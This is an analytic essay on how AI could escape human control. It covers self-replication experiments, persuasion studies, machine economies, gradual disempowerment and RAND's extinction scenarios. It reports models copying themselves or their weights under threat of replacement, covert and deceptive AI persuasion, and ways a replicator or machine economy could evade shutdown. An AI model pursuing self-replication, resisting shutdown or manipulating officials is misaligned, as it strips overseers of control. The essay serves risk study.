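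The simplified tests left out some security steps, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), gives more of the results. GLM-5.2 spread a model to all eight machines on an isolated network in four runs out of five, and to seven in the other. Like Claude in Palisade's experiment, it was spreading a model other than itself, in this case one with 8 billion parameters. When each generation passed on notes about the problems it had solved, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. In the notation above, p can therefore rise during an outbreak without anyone retraining the model.

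The hardware results suggest that a replicator on household devices would run slowly. The researchers bought fifteen television boxes for $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, writing a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a replicator would take days to double.

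But it would be hard to shut down, because no central machine controls it and millions of suitable devices exist. Criminals have already infected more than two million devices in a single network, Kimwolf. Two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with fifteen devices per copy. Together, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, roughly as many as a few dozen high-end data-centre chips.

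### Why replication is not enough for prepotence

For years, some programs have spread faster than people could respond. Guan and colleagues report that in 2017 the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's health service, and that NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage later that year. Neither program used AI or came close to transforming the Earth. A self-copying program would need much more than speed to become prepotent.

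A self-replicating AI would need a lot of useful computing power as well as many copies. These tend to conflict, because small models can run almost anywhere but are weak, while the most capable models may need specialised hardware that few places have. Air and colleagues note that a rogue frontier model would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, though they expect these barriers to fall as small models improve. A replicator that captured large data centres would have far more computing power than one running on television boxes, but it would be easier to find because people know where large data centres are.

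It would also have to survive everyone in the world working together to remove it, which is much harder than surviving one company's security team. The experiments provide very little information about q, the rate at which defenders would remove copies, because Palisade's targets had no active defences and the Toronto worm made no attempt to hide. A copy that carries its own weights can keep running after its parent is gone, but it still needs a powered machine. Even if a few dormant copies outlasted every attempt to remove them, they would only be impossible to eradicate, which may already be true of some computer viruses.

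A system that can spread may not try to do so unprompted. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by late 2025. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models did try to copy themselves or their weights, typically after researchers had put them under a particular pressure, such as a threat of replacement. A worm that someone released deliberately would not need to develop this behavior spontaneously, because it would be instructed to spread.

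Finally, the copies would have to do something that changed the planet. Ten thousand copies of a model that could barely install itself would mostly be a nuisance. Copying a first-rate researcher, or a system able to run factories, that many times could matter enormously, because replication would multiply another dangerous ability. Critch and Krueger's original replicator would change the planet just by copying itself, since it turns the Earth's materials into more of itself. It would keep growing after it ran out of existing computers, but it would need machines that can build machines, and experiments with software don't test for that.

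## Persuading people and institutions to give up control

The third route to prepotence is to persuade people to hand over what the system needs, which requires neither superior technology nor rapid copying. Critch and Krueger call this persuasive ability "social acumen." To show that this route is possible in principle, they point to the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one person's words during a time of geopolitical unrest.

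A system that persuaded people and institutions to give up control might leave every means of shutting it down intact. The power switch would still work, but the person entitled to order a shutdown would not want to, or would have signed away the right. In the earlier sum of delays, T(interrupt) might be 35 seconds while T(authorise) would be infinite.

### Whether persuasion alone could be enough

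Under the unanimity clause, everyone suddenly wants to stop the system, so persuasion could make a system prepotent only by getting people to give it something they could not take back, such as command of automated weapons.

Critch and Krueger's historical example is Hitler, whose words helped him win a state and an army that his enemies needed a world war to defeat. Even this catastrophe was stoppable by the 2020 definition, because the killing would have ended if everyone, including the people carrying out his orders, had suddenly agreed to stop.

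Losing the will to intervene is still dangerous, because a system that nobody with authority wanted to stop could keep acquiring resources until stopping it became impossible.

How much persuasion it would take to transfer control depends on who has to be persuaded. Changing one citizen's opinion transfers no control by itself. An official can transfer control by signing an order, though colleagues, courts or a successor can often reverse it. Once a whole institution has adopted the change, its rules, budget and staff support it, and replacing one official no longer undoes it. The experiments below measured the opinions and small actions of members of the public, so they provide only indirect evidence about officials and institutions.

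### Changing one person's opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, which the UK AI Security Institute helped to run. The experiment involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

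The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, getting from 9.4 to 20 points would take nearly seven tenfold increases. Training may be a faster way to improve. A second model, built to choose the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies, raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9.

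Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

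In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a second team from the institute and several universities, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how much opinions on British policy questions shifted, relative to a non-political chat.

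| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Shift, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Practice against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
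| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the volume of information, and might shrink if people had weeks to check the claims. Without that time, people judged accuracy poorly. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up.

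Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

Repeated conversations might make up for the fading. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by a points, and that a fraction r of any shift survives until the next one. If the effects simply add up, the total approaches:

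a + ar + ar² + … = a/(1 − r)

If each monthly conversation adds 9.4 points and r = 0.4, the shift levels off at about 15.7 points just after each conversation and 6.3 just before the next. More frequent conversations would raise this limit, unless people stopped responding to arguments they had already heard. Nobody has established whether the effects add up in this way.

*This House Debates AI* (2026) reports closer results from formal debates between a language model and human experts, in which independent raters chose the winners. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and ranked sixth of 21 debaters by average score.

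### Getting people to act

Giving up control is an action, and people's opinions are a poor guide to what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 people to support real petitions. In the second, people who had talked to a persuasive model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign.

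The models mostly got signatures from people who already sympathised with the cause. Similarly, a system might gain power by finding officials who already wanted to give AI more authority and encouraging them to act, without needing to convert its opponents.

In another part of the experts' contest with AI, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is also much easier than giving up control of something valuable.

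### Doubts about persuasion outside experiments

The people in these studies had agreed to talk to a persuader and were paid to do so. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

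Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). Another group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by one point, too little to distinguish from zero.

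Part of the reason was that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users it was trying to influence never encountered it. Even after adjusting for this, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 on those it reached. Targeted users were also slightly more likely than others to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. If a company or a misaligned model pushed harder, users would probably notice sooner.

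Attention is scarce in political campaigns too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that experimented with AI text messages before the American midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbots, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations.

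Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversational AI, since advertisements aren't conversations and many other things affect elections. His evidence on foreign influence campaigns is more relevant. None of the five campaigns described in OpenAI's first report on them drew much engagement from real people, although the people running them had few scruples.

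Existing chatbots also push people in different directions. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 ChatGPT users who asked the same questions with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party. Raters found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes less careful answers, including wrong voting information and recommendations of candidates. Neither describes a coordinated push towards one outcome, which a system seeking control would need.

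People can also learn to resist AI persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), volunteers who had played the part of a language model in training were harder for an AI to persuade. The exercise multiplied the odds of successful persuasion by 0.58, which would lower a 50 per cent success rate to about 37 per cent. Distrust of AI may not be enough, because researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

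### Scale, trust and routine advice

Small effects can still matter if they reach enough people. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. One percent of 100 million voters is a million people, which could decide a close election. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. Persuading a million voters would then cost $48 million to $75 million, which a government could easily afford. The provider of a popular chatbot could avoid much of the cost of reaching people, because they already use its product.

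Rival campaigns can offset each other's messages if both have good AI. But they may have to use models from the same few developers, who can decide which positions those models will argue for. If the models also shared an unintended preference for giving AI more authority, competition between campaigns would do little to counteract it. Models have also complied with requests to persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that four leading chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation.

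The experts' contest involved strangers, and people may listen more to an adviser they know. In the field experiment, covert persuasion had a larger effect on users who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Deception might help too. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) discusses a covert experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. University of Zurich researchers used GPT-4o to run accounts that lied about who they were, in one case posing as a trauma counsellor. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98 per cent of real users. Linch considers the experiment unethical but more realistic because of the lying. The forum was still an unusually favourable setting, since its users had asked for counterarguments. Overall, Linch puts AI's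 persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's, well below what the laboratory results suggest.

### Officials with authority

Officials have more at stake than paid volunteers, hear from rival advisers and usually have to justify their decisions to someone else. But a system would need to influence only a few of them, and might have months to do it. It might also not face the shortage of openings that hampered the covert chatbot, since a minister might ask an AI assistant directly how much oversight AI needs.

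The persuasion need not be dishonest. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both sides and show them true evidence that it does. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could become superhumanly persuasive by this method alone. A government department might save money and make better decisions by letting an AI system run its procurement, and so might other departments. Each decision to delegate could benefit the department that made it, while the government as a whole lost the staff and knowledge it needed to reverse those decisions. Businesses can delegate work for similar reasons without any persuasion.

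A sudden transfer of control would more likely need deception. In RAND's exercise, the players' response depended on whom they blamed, so a system that controlled the evidence reaching officials might keep governments from cooperating by naming the wrong culprit.

### Shifting a whole institution

Institutions often require several people to agree, which makes persuasion harder. In the contest between AI and human experts, 48 per cent of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI had the same success with each of nine officials who opposed giving it control, and that each decided independently:

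- If one official could approve the transfer alone, the chance of approval would be 48 per cent.
- If a majority had to agree, it would be about 45 per cent.
- If all nine had to agree, it would be 0.48⁹, or about one in 740.

A rule that lets any one member block a transfer therefore gives far more protection than majority voting. But real officials influence each other, and a persuader could exploit that. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts changing what people expect others to do as a form of persuasion, and gives the example of convincing each general that the others support a coup. If each general then joins because he expects the rest to, the initially false belief becomes true, even if none of them has changed his mind about whether the coup is a good idea.

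The generals could protect themselves by talking to each other directly, but this would work less well if AI assistants wrote and summarised most of their messages. It would work even less well if they all relied on the same model for advice, because their decisions would no longer be independent. Persuading all nine officials might then be only slightly harder than persuading one.

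## An economy of machines that could run without people

Research ability, replication and persuasion can each make a single system dangerous. But many systems could also become prepotent together, even if people could easily stop any one of them and nobody intended the result. The 2020 definition covers this case, since rival companies' products can count as one system. In the earlier notation, m(humanity, t) could be infinite for the whole even if it is small for every part.

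Critch and Krueger call this "uncoordinated" development. They expect powerful AI to multiply soon after someone gets it to work, because its makers can sell copies, competitors can reproduce its abilities, and outsiders will want some control over it. Safety research that considers only one person instructing one machine would then apply only to a brief early period.

### Two products that combine

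In the simplest case, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages an online service for developing machine-learning software. The system lacks one key cognitive ability, so people can still stop it. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm that happens to supply that ability. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, starts using it and becomes prepotent.

Each group could have tested its own product thoroughly and found nothing wrong. Some members of both groups might have foreseen the combination and carried on anyway, much as countries keep emitting carbon because each benefits from doing so. Critch and Krueger warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution", technology that is harmless on its own but could eventually combine into something humanity could not survive.

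They want trusted assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. Assessors could not test every combination, since a thousand published components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. They could narrow the search by asking which abilities the strongest systems still lack.

Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when the Toronto worm turned security warnings, published to help defenders, into new attacks. But a few extra attacks are much less than a key cognitive ability.

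*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. This approach seems better suited to the problem than testing products one at a time. Ecologists are used to the idea that two species can transform a lake in ways nobody could have predicted by studying either alone.

### Firms that no longer need people

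Critch and Krueger's larger case develops in four steps:

1. Idealistic people set up autonomous corporations, which are companies run by AI, to make industries such as finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent.
2. These companies outcompete human institutions and replace them.
3. Some of them move into mining, oil drilling or forestry and supply raw materials to the others.
4. Some combination of the companies becomes able to sustain and expand an economy entirely without people.

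At the fourth step people lose their bargaining power, because the companies no longer need anything from them. Critch and Krueger think the machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent, although nobody in particular would be responsible for building or releasing it.

A machine economy that did not need to trade with people would not necessarily be prepotent, because people can do more than refuse to trade. A government that cannot bargain with a company can still cancel its legal status, seize its mines or cut its cables. The machine economy would be prepotent only if these measures failed too. They might fail because the machines could defend their sites, or because people could no longer feed themselves without the companies.

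*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story about how such an economy might lead to mass starvation. Robots become common from 2027, and some countries later grant them legal rights. In 2030 fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers. People become a minority of customers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pays better than growing food. The world abandons agriculture, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years.

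The story is an illustration and its dates are not a forecast, but its economics are more plausible than they may sound. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place can generate about a gigawatt-hour a year, worth $40,000 at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a hectare of wheat usually sells for less than $2,000. Farms survive partly because there is plenty of other land for panels, and partly because hungry people would pay far more for wheat if it became scarce. People without an income could not outbid the machines for farmland by paying more for food.

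### What self-sufficiency would require

A self-sufficient machine economy would have to replace everything that wears out, including the machines that make the replacements. None of the industries it would need can do this today without people. The table shows roughly how machines and people divide the work.

| Requirement | What machines already do | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Balance supply and demand from moment to moment | Maintain power stations, supply fuel and repair lines after storms |
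| Chips | Carry silicon wafers between tools and process them | Install and service the tools, and make their parts and chemicals |
| Repair | Detect faulty computers and move work elsewhere | Replace failed parts and fix cooling and wiring |
| Mining | Drive trucks and drills at some mines | Maintain the equipment and open new mines |
| Transport | Steer ships and aircraft, move containers and drive some vehicles | Handle awkward cargo and repair vehicles, roads and ports |
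| Robots | Weld, lift and assemble in carefully arranged factories | Build, repair and reset the robots, and do work in unfamiliar places |

Robots matter most because good enough robots could take over the human work in every other row. In a paper on robotics and AI, RAND warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying AI-enabled adversaries. That would give a hostile system bodies very quickly, but the robots might not be able to maintain themselves or build more. RAND also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the risks if people apply them properly.

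The share of work that machines do is a misleading measure of their self-sufficiency. In an economy with ten essential links, none of which can run for long without the others, machines could run nine unaided and people could still stop all ten by refusing to work on the last. Once someone automates that link, people lose this veto. Human leverage could therefore seem almost unchanged for years and then disappear with one advance, which a company might have made only to save on wages.

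The veto would take time to work. A gas-fired power station may stop soon after its gas runs out, but a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might run for years. If nobody replaced failed machines and a tenth of those remaining failed each year, half would still be working after about six and a half years. With three-tenths failing each year, that time would fall to just under two years.

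Even so, this dependence is probably the strongest lever people now have over AI as a whole. Nuclear pulses require planners to choose targets, and hunter/killer programs have to find the rogue system. Withdrawing labour requires neither, because every copy needs electricity and working hardware wherever it is. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, supports this by predicting that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

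Deliberately refusing to work in order to stop an AI system would be harder. A system with money could pay some technicians to keep working, or threaten them, and a few thousand might be enough to keep important sites running. A walkout by power workers would also cut off electricity to hospitals and water pumps. Refusing to make or install new chips would do much less harm at first, but would take longer to have an effect.

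The unanimity clause assumes that everyone acts together, so no one would keep working for the system during a strike. A system that still needs human labour could therefore be stopped and is not prepotent, unless it could finish an irreversible change before its equipment wore out.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger wrote with Kulveit and others, explains how people might lose influence before machines became fully self-sufficient. It starts from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part. AI could weaken that need in all three.

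| Area | Why people have influence now | How AI could weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Companies need workers and customers | Machines do more of the work and account for more of the spending |
| Culture | People create ideas and pass them on | AI produces more of what people read, watch and discuss |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Governments collect revenue from automated companies and use AI to do officials' work |

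The losses could reinforce each other. Workers who lose their jobs pay less tax, so their government depends more on automated companies and has more reason to please them. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work also has less to fear from a strike. The companies can use their profits to lobby for further automation. AI systems that write much of the news might make handing over more decisions seem natural, and might make it harder for people to organise against it.

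Making each AI system obey its owner would not necessarily help. A perfectly obedient system might correctly tell a company that replacing its remaining staff would let it beat its rivals, and then replace them when asked. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats this as the default outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI systems with their users, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

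David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that if people's only income came from the state, many would in effect become full-time activists, competing to get more for their own group. He also said others might argue that the resources needed to support people could instead run millions of virtual beings that seemed more sympathetic and moral.

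Critics think owners would have the means and the motive to prevent this. People could hold shares and have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax machines' income. Competition might also push the wages of AI systems down to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete. But it finds the argument convincing only if the AI systems are misaligned or if a few people end up with the power.

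Defenders of the argument reply that property and taxation both depend on the state, which would have less reason to protect ordinary citizens. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still earn a wage, but in an automated economy they might have no other source of income.

Much of the disagreement is about competition. If two groups each ask their AI systems for as much power as possible, but the second also insists on keeping people in charge, defenders expect the first to win because it accepts fewer constraints. Critics answer that an aligned system could compete just as hard for the second group and still let people decide how to use what it gained. They also think that keeping people alive would cost very little. One estimate is that feeding everyone takes about 1 per cent of world output, or roughly 40 cents per person a day, which is enough for some staple food but not much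 else.

The critics seem right that aligned AI would make it much easier for some people to keep control. Their argument is less reassuring for everyone else, and it depends on alignment taking little extra time or money. If making a system trustworthy delays its release by several months, a less careful competitor may win.

If a handful of owners kept control of the machine economy, it would not be prepotent, even if everyone else were powerless, because those owners could still stop it. It could become prepotent if their control were only formal. Defenders of this idea compare such owners to the British monarch, in whose name officials collect taxes that the monarch cannot spend. But British monarchs lost their powers through civil war, revolution and the threat of more, and they knew it was happening. This is some reason to doubt that today's rulers would lose power without resisting.

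### Why side effects could be enough

A machine economy that people could not stop might kill them without any AI system wanting to. Critch and Krueger call their reasoning the "human fragility argument":

- People need oxygen, liquid water and digestible food, as well as suitable temperatures and air pressure, and low levels of radiation and poisons. Machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
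- Prepotent AI would, by definition, change the whole Earth in ways that people could not stop or reverse.
- Any particular change might be unlikely to make the Earth uninhabitable, but many kinds of change could build up over time, and breaking just one of these conditions would be enough.

If there are n conditions and each has an independent probability ε of failing, the chance that at least one fails is:

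P = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With seven conditions and a 5 per cent chance of losing each, P is about 30 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of losing each, P is about 79 per cent. Real conditions are not independent, since a change in temperature also affects water and food, so these figures only show how small risks can add up.

Waste heat is a more physical example. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and nearly all of it ends up as heat, which averages about 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface. A machine economy that got 100 times as much power from nuclear reactors would release about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Starting from today's 20 terawatts and doubling every year, its power use would reach that level in under seven years and ten times that level three or four years later. Cleaner reactors would not help,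 because the heat comes from using the energy.

Some critics doubt that people would fail to coordinate while industry was visibly heating the planet. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a machine economy would get that far, but once the economy was prepotent, people could no longer stop it by coordinating.

The argument is weaker when it moves from "most possible changes would kill people" to "the change that happens probably would". Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But a machine economy would grow out of a human one and inherit equipment designed for the Earth's present climate, and perhaps laws and habits that protect people. Machines also have to keep cool, so they might limit heating for their own sake.

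Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, which they do not estimate. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems should be expected to fail catastrophically, but also research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident. A prepotent machine economy would have to match those organisations' safety record indefinitely, and people could not switch it off after a near miss. The argument is a good reason not to build such an economy without extensive safety work, but it does not establish that extinction would follow.

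### RAND's study of deliberate extinction

Critch and Tsimerman sort catastrophes that kill all or nearly all people by whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system intended it. Their starvation story counts as unintentional because most people die from the loss of farmland, although machines also kill some violent protesters.

RAND's 2025 report concerns the deliberate kind. Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try, and examined three methods:

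- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- A pandemic was a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached. AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
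- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale change to the climate, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. It would take a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year.

According to The Sociable, the RAND researchers called the geoengineering scenario a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. They also noted that an attacker could combine methods, such as by aiming nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic.

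They concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of causing it, control of key physical systems through computers, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't catch it. Vermeer's article adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, replied a month later that RAND had set the wrong threshold, because an advanced AI system would not be limited to three methods and would not have to kill everyone to take control. The group pointed to the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI system that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at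 any speed. It might also take control without much violence, by manipulating what people believed or by stealing money and hiring them.

This is a good objection to using RAND's findings as evidence that people would keep control, but a weaker objection to the findings themselves, because the RAND team deliberately asked a narrower question. The Dutch example also leaves out that the bombing followed several days of fighting against an invading army, that the occupiers then relied on Dutch workers and officials to keep the country running, and that outside armies eventually drove them out. Nobody would be left outside to rescue humanity from a system that controlled the whole world, but such a system might depend on its subjects as the occupiers did.

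RAND's requirement for a deliberate objective also depends on people still being able to intervene. RAND thought that nobody could produce enough greenhouse gas by accident because the producer would have to hide the work from human observers. A prepotent machine economy could release the same gases as industrial waste without hiding them, and people who measured the rising concentrations would be unable to shut down the factories. The geoengineering result therefore supports the physical premise of the human fragility argument, that an industrial quantity of the wrong gas could make the Earth uninhabitable.

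The requirement that machines survive without human maintainers applies to accidents as well as attacks. If pollution killed the people who ran the power stations and repaired the factories, a machine economy that still needed them would break down, and the pollution might stop in time for some people to survive. A self-sufficient machine economy would keep polluting after those workers died.

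## How much capability would be enough to dominate human resistance

A self-sufficient machine economy could outlast a labor strike, but people could also try to dismantle it by force. Writers on AI risk disagree about how capable AI would have to be to defeat them. Some think it would need to be much better than people at almost everything. Others think a lead in one field would be enough, or human-level ability in enough copies. Some doubt that capability is the most important factor.

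### A lead in everything or in one thing

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system could come to far exceed the best human minds in practically every field.
2. A system that far ahead could get whatever it lacked, including money, computers and weapons, and could avoid plans that people might detect in time.
3. Systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and stay in operation.
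4. So people probably could not stop such a system from taking control.

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky summarises the abilities Bostrom has in mind: improving AI, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning, and inventing weapons that are cheap and quick to build. Improving AI matters most because a system that can do it may be able to gain the other abilities, so Bostrom's superintelligence could begin with a lead in that field alone.

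Critch and Krueger don't rely on Bostrom's first and third premises, since they think a lead in research, copying or persuasion might be enough. They also ask why humans, a product of random evolution, should be unsurpassable at controlling their physical environment. This is a good reason to think prepotent AI is possible, but it doesn't show how large a lead such an AI would need.

Critics can deny Critch and Krueger's claim that one ability would be enough. If a system could break into any computer, people could still disconnect their machines and go back to older equipment, at enormous cost. The claim seems most plausible for research, because a lead there could produce leads in other abilities. It seems least plausible for persuasion, which would largely fail if everyone suddenly agreed to resist the system.

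### Human-level ability in large numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat people without being better than them at anything. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build an AI system that can do nearly anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer.
2. Its owner could soon run hundreds of millions of copies, which could earn enough money to run billions.
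3. The copies would coordinate with each other against people.
4. They could find places to run where people could not switch them off.

He concludes that they could overcome all of humanity. He assumes the third premise for the sake of argument and leaves motive to other essays. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this route "supernumerosity" and imagine millions of human-level systems in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems.

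The second premise depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. If training took C operations, each copy needs r operations per second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, then the computers used for training could run this many copies for a year:

n = C / (r × 3.15 × 10⁷)

Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. He set C at 10³⁰ and r at 10¹⁴, which gives about 317 million copies, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

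No known training run has come close to 10³⁰ operations. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. With the same r, the computers that trained Grok 4 could run about 160,000 copies, roughly the workforce of one very large company.

But an owner could also run copies on computers that weren't used in the training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. An H100 running at full speed can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough for ten of Karnofsky's copies.

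Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, instead projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, for 2025 to 2027. They calculated how many chips manufacturers could make with that memory and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. If the agents ran on the best current models, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent can work 168 hours a week and an employee about 40, that means 33 million to 167 million agents at once.

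| Computing power | Calculation | Copies or agents at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A future training run of 10³⁰ operations | 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) | 317 million |
| The Grok 4 training run | 5 × 10²⁶ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) | 160,000 |
| 17.1 million H100-equivalents | 17.1 million × 10¹⁵ / 10¹⁴ | 171 million |
| Chips from 2025 to 2027, running the best current models | (140 to 700 million) × 40 / 168 | 33 to 167 million |
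| The same chips, running the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chips × agents per chip | 1.9 billion |

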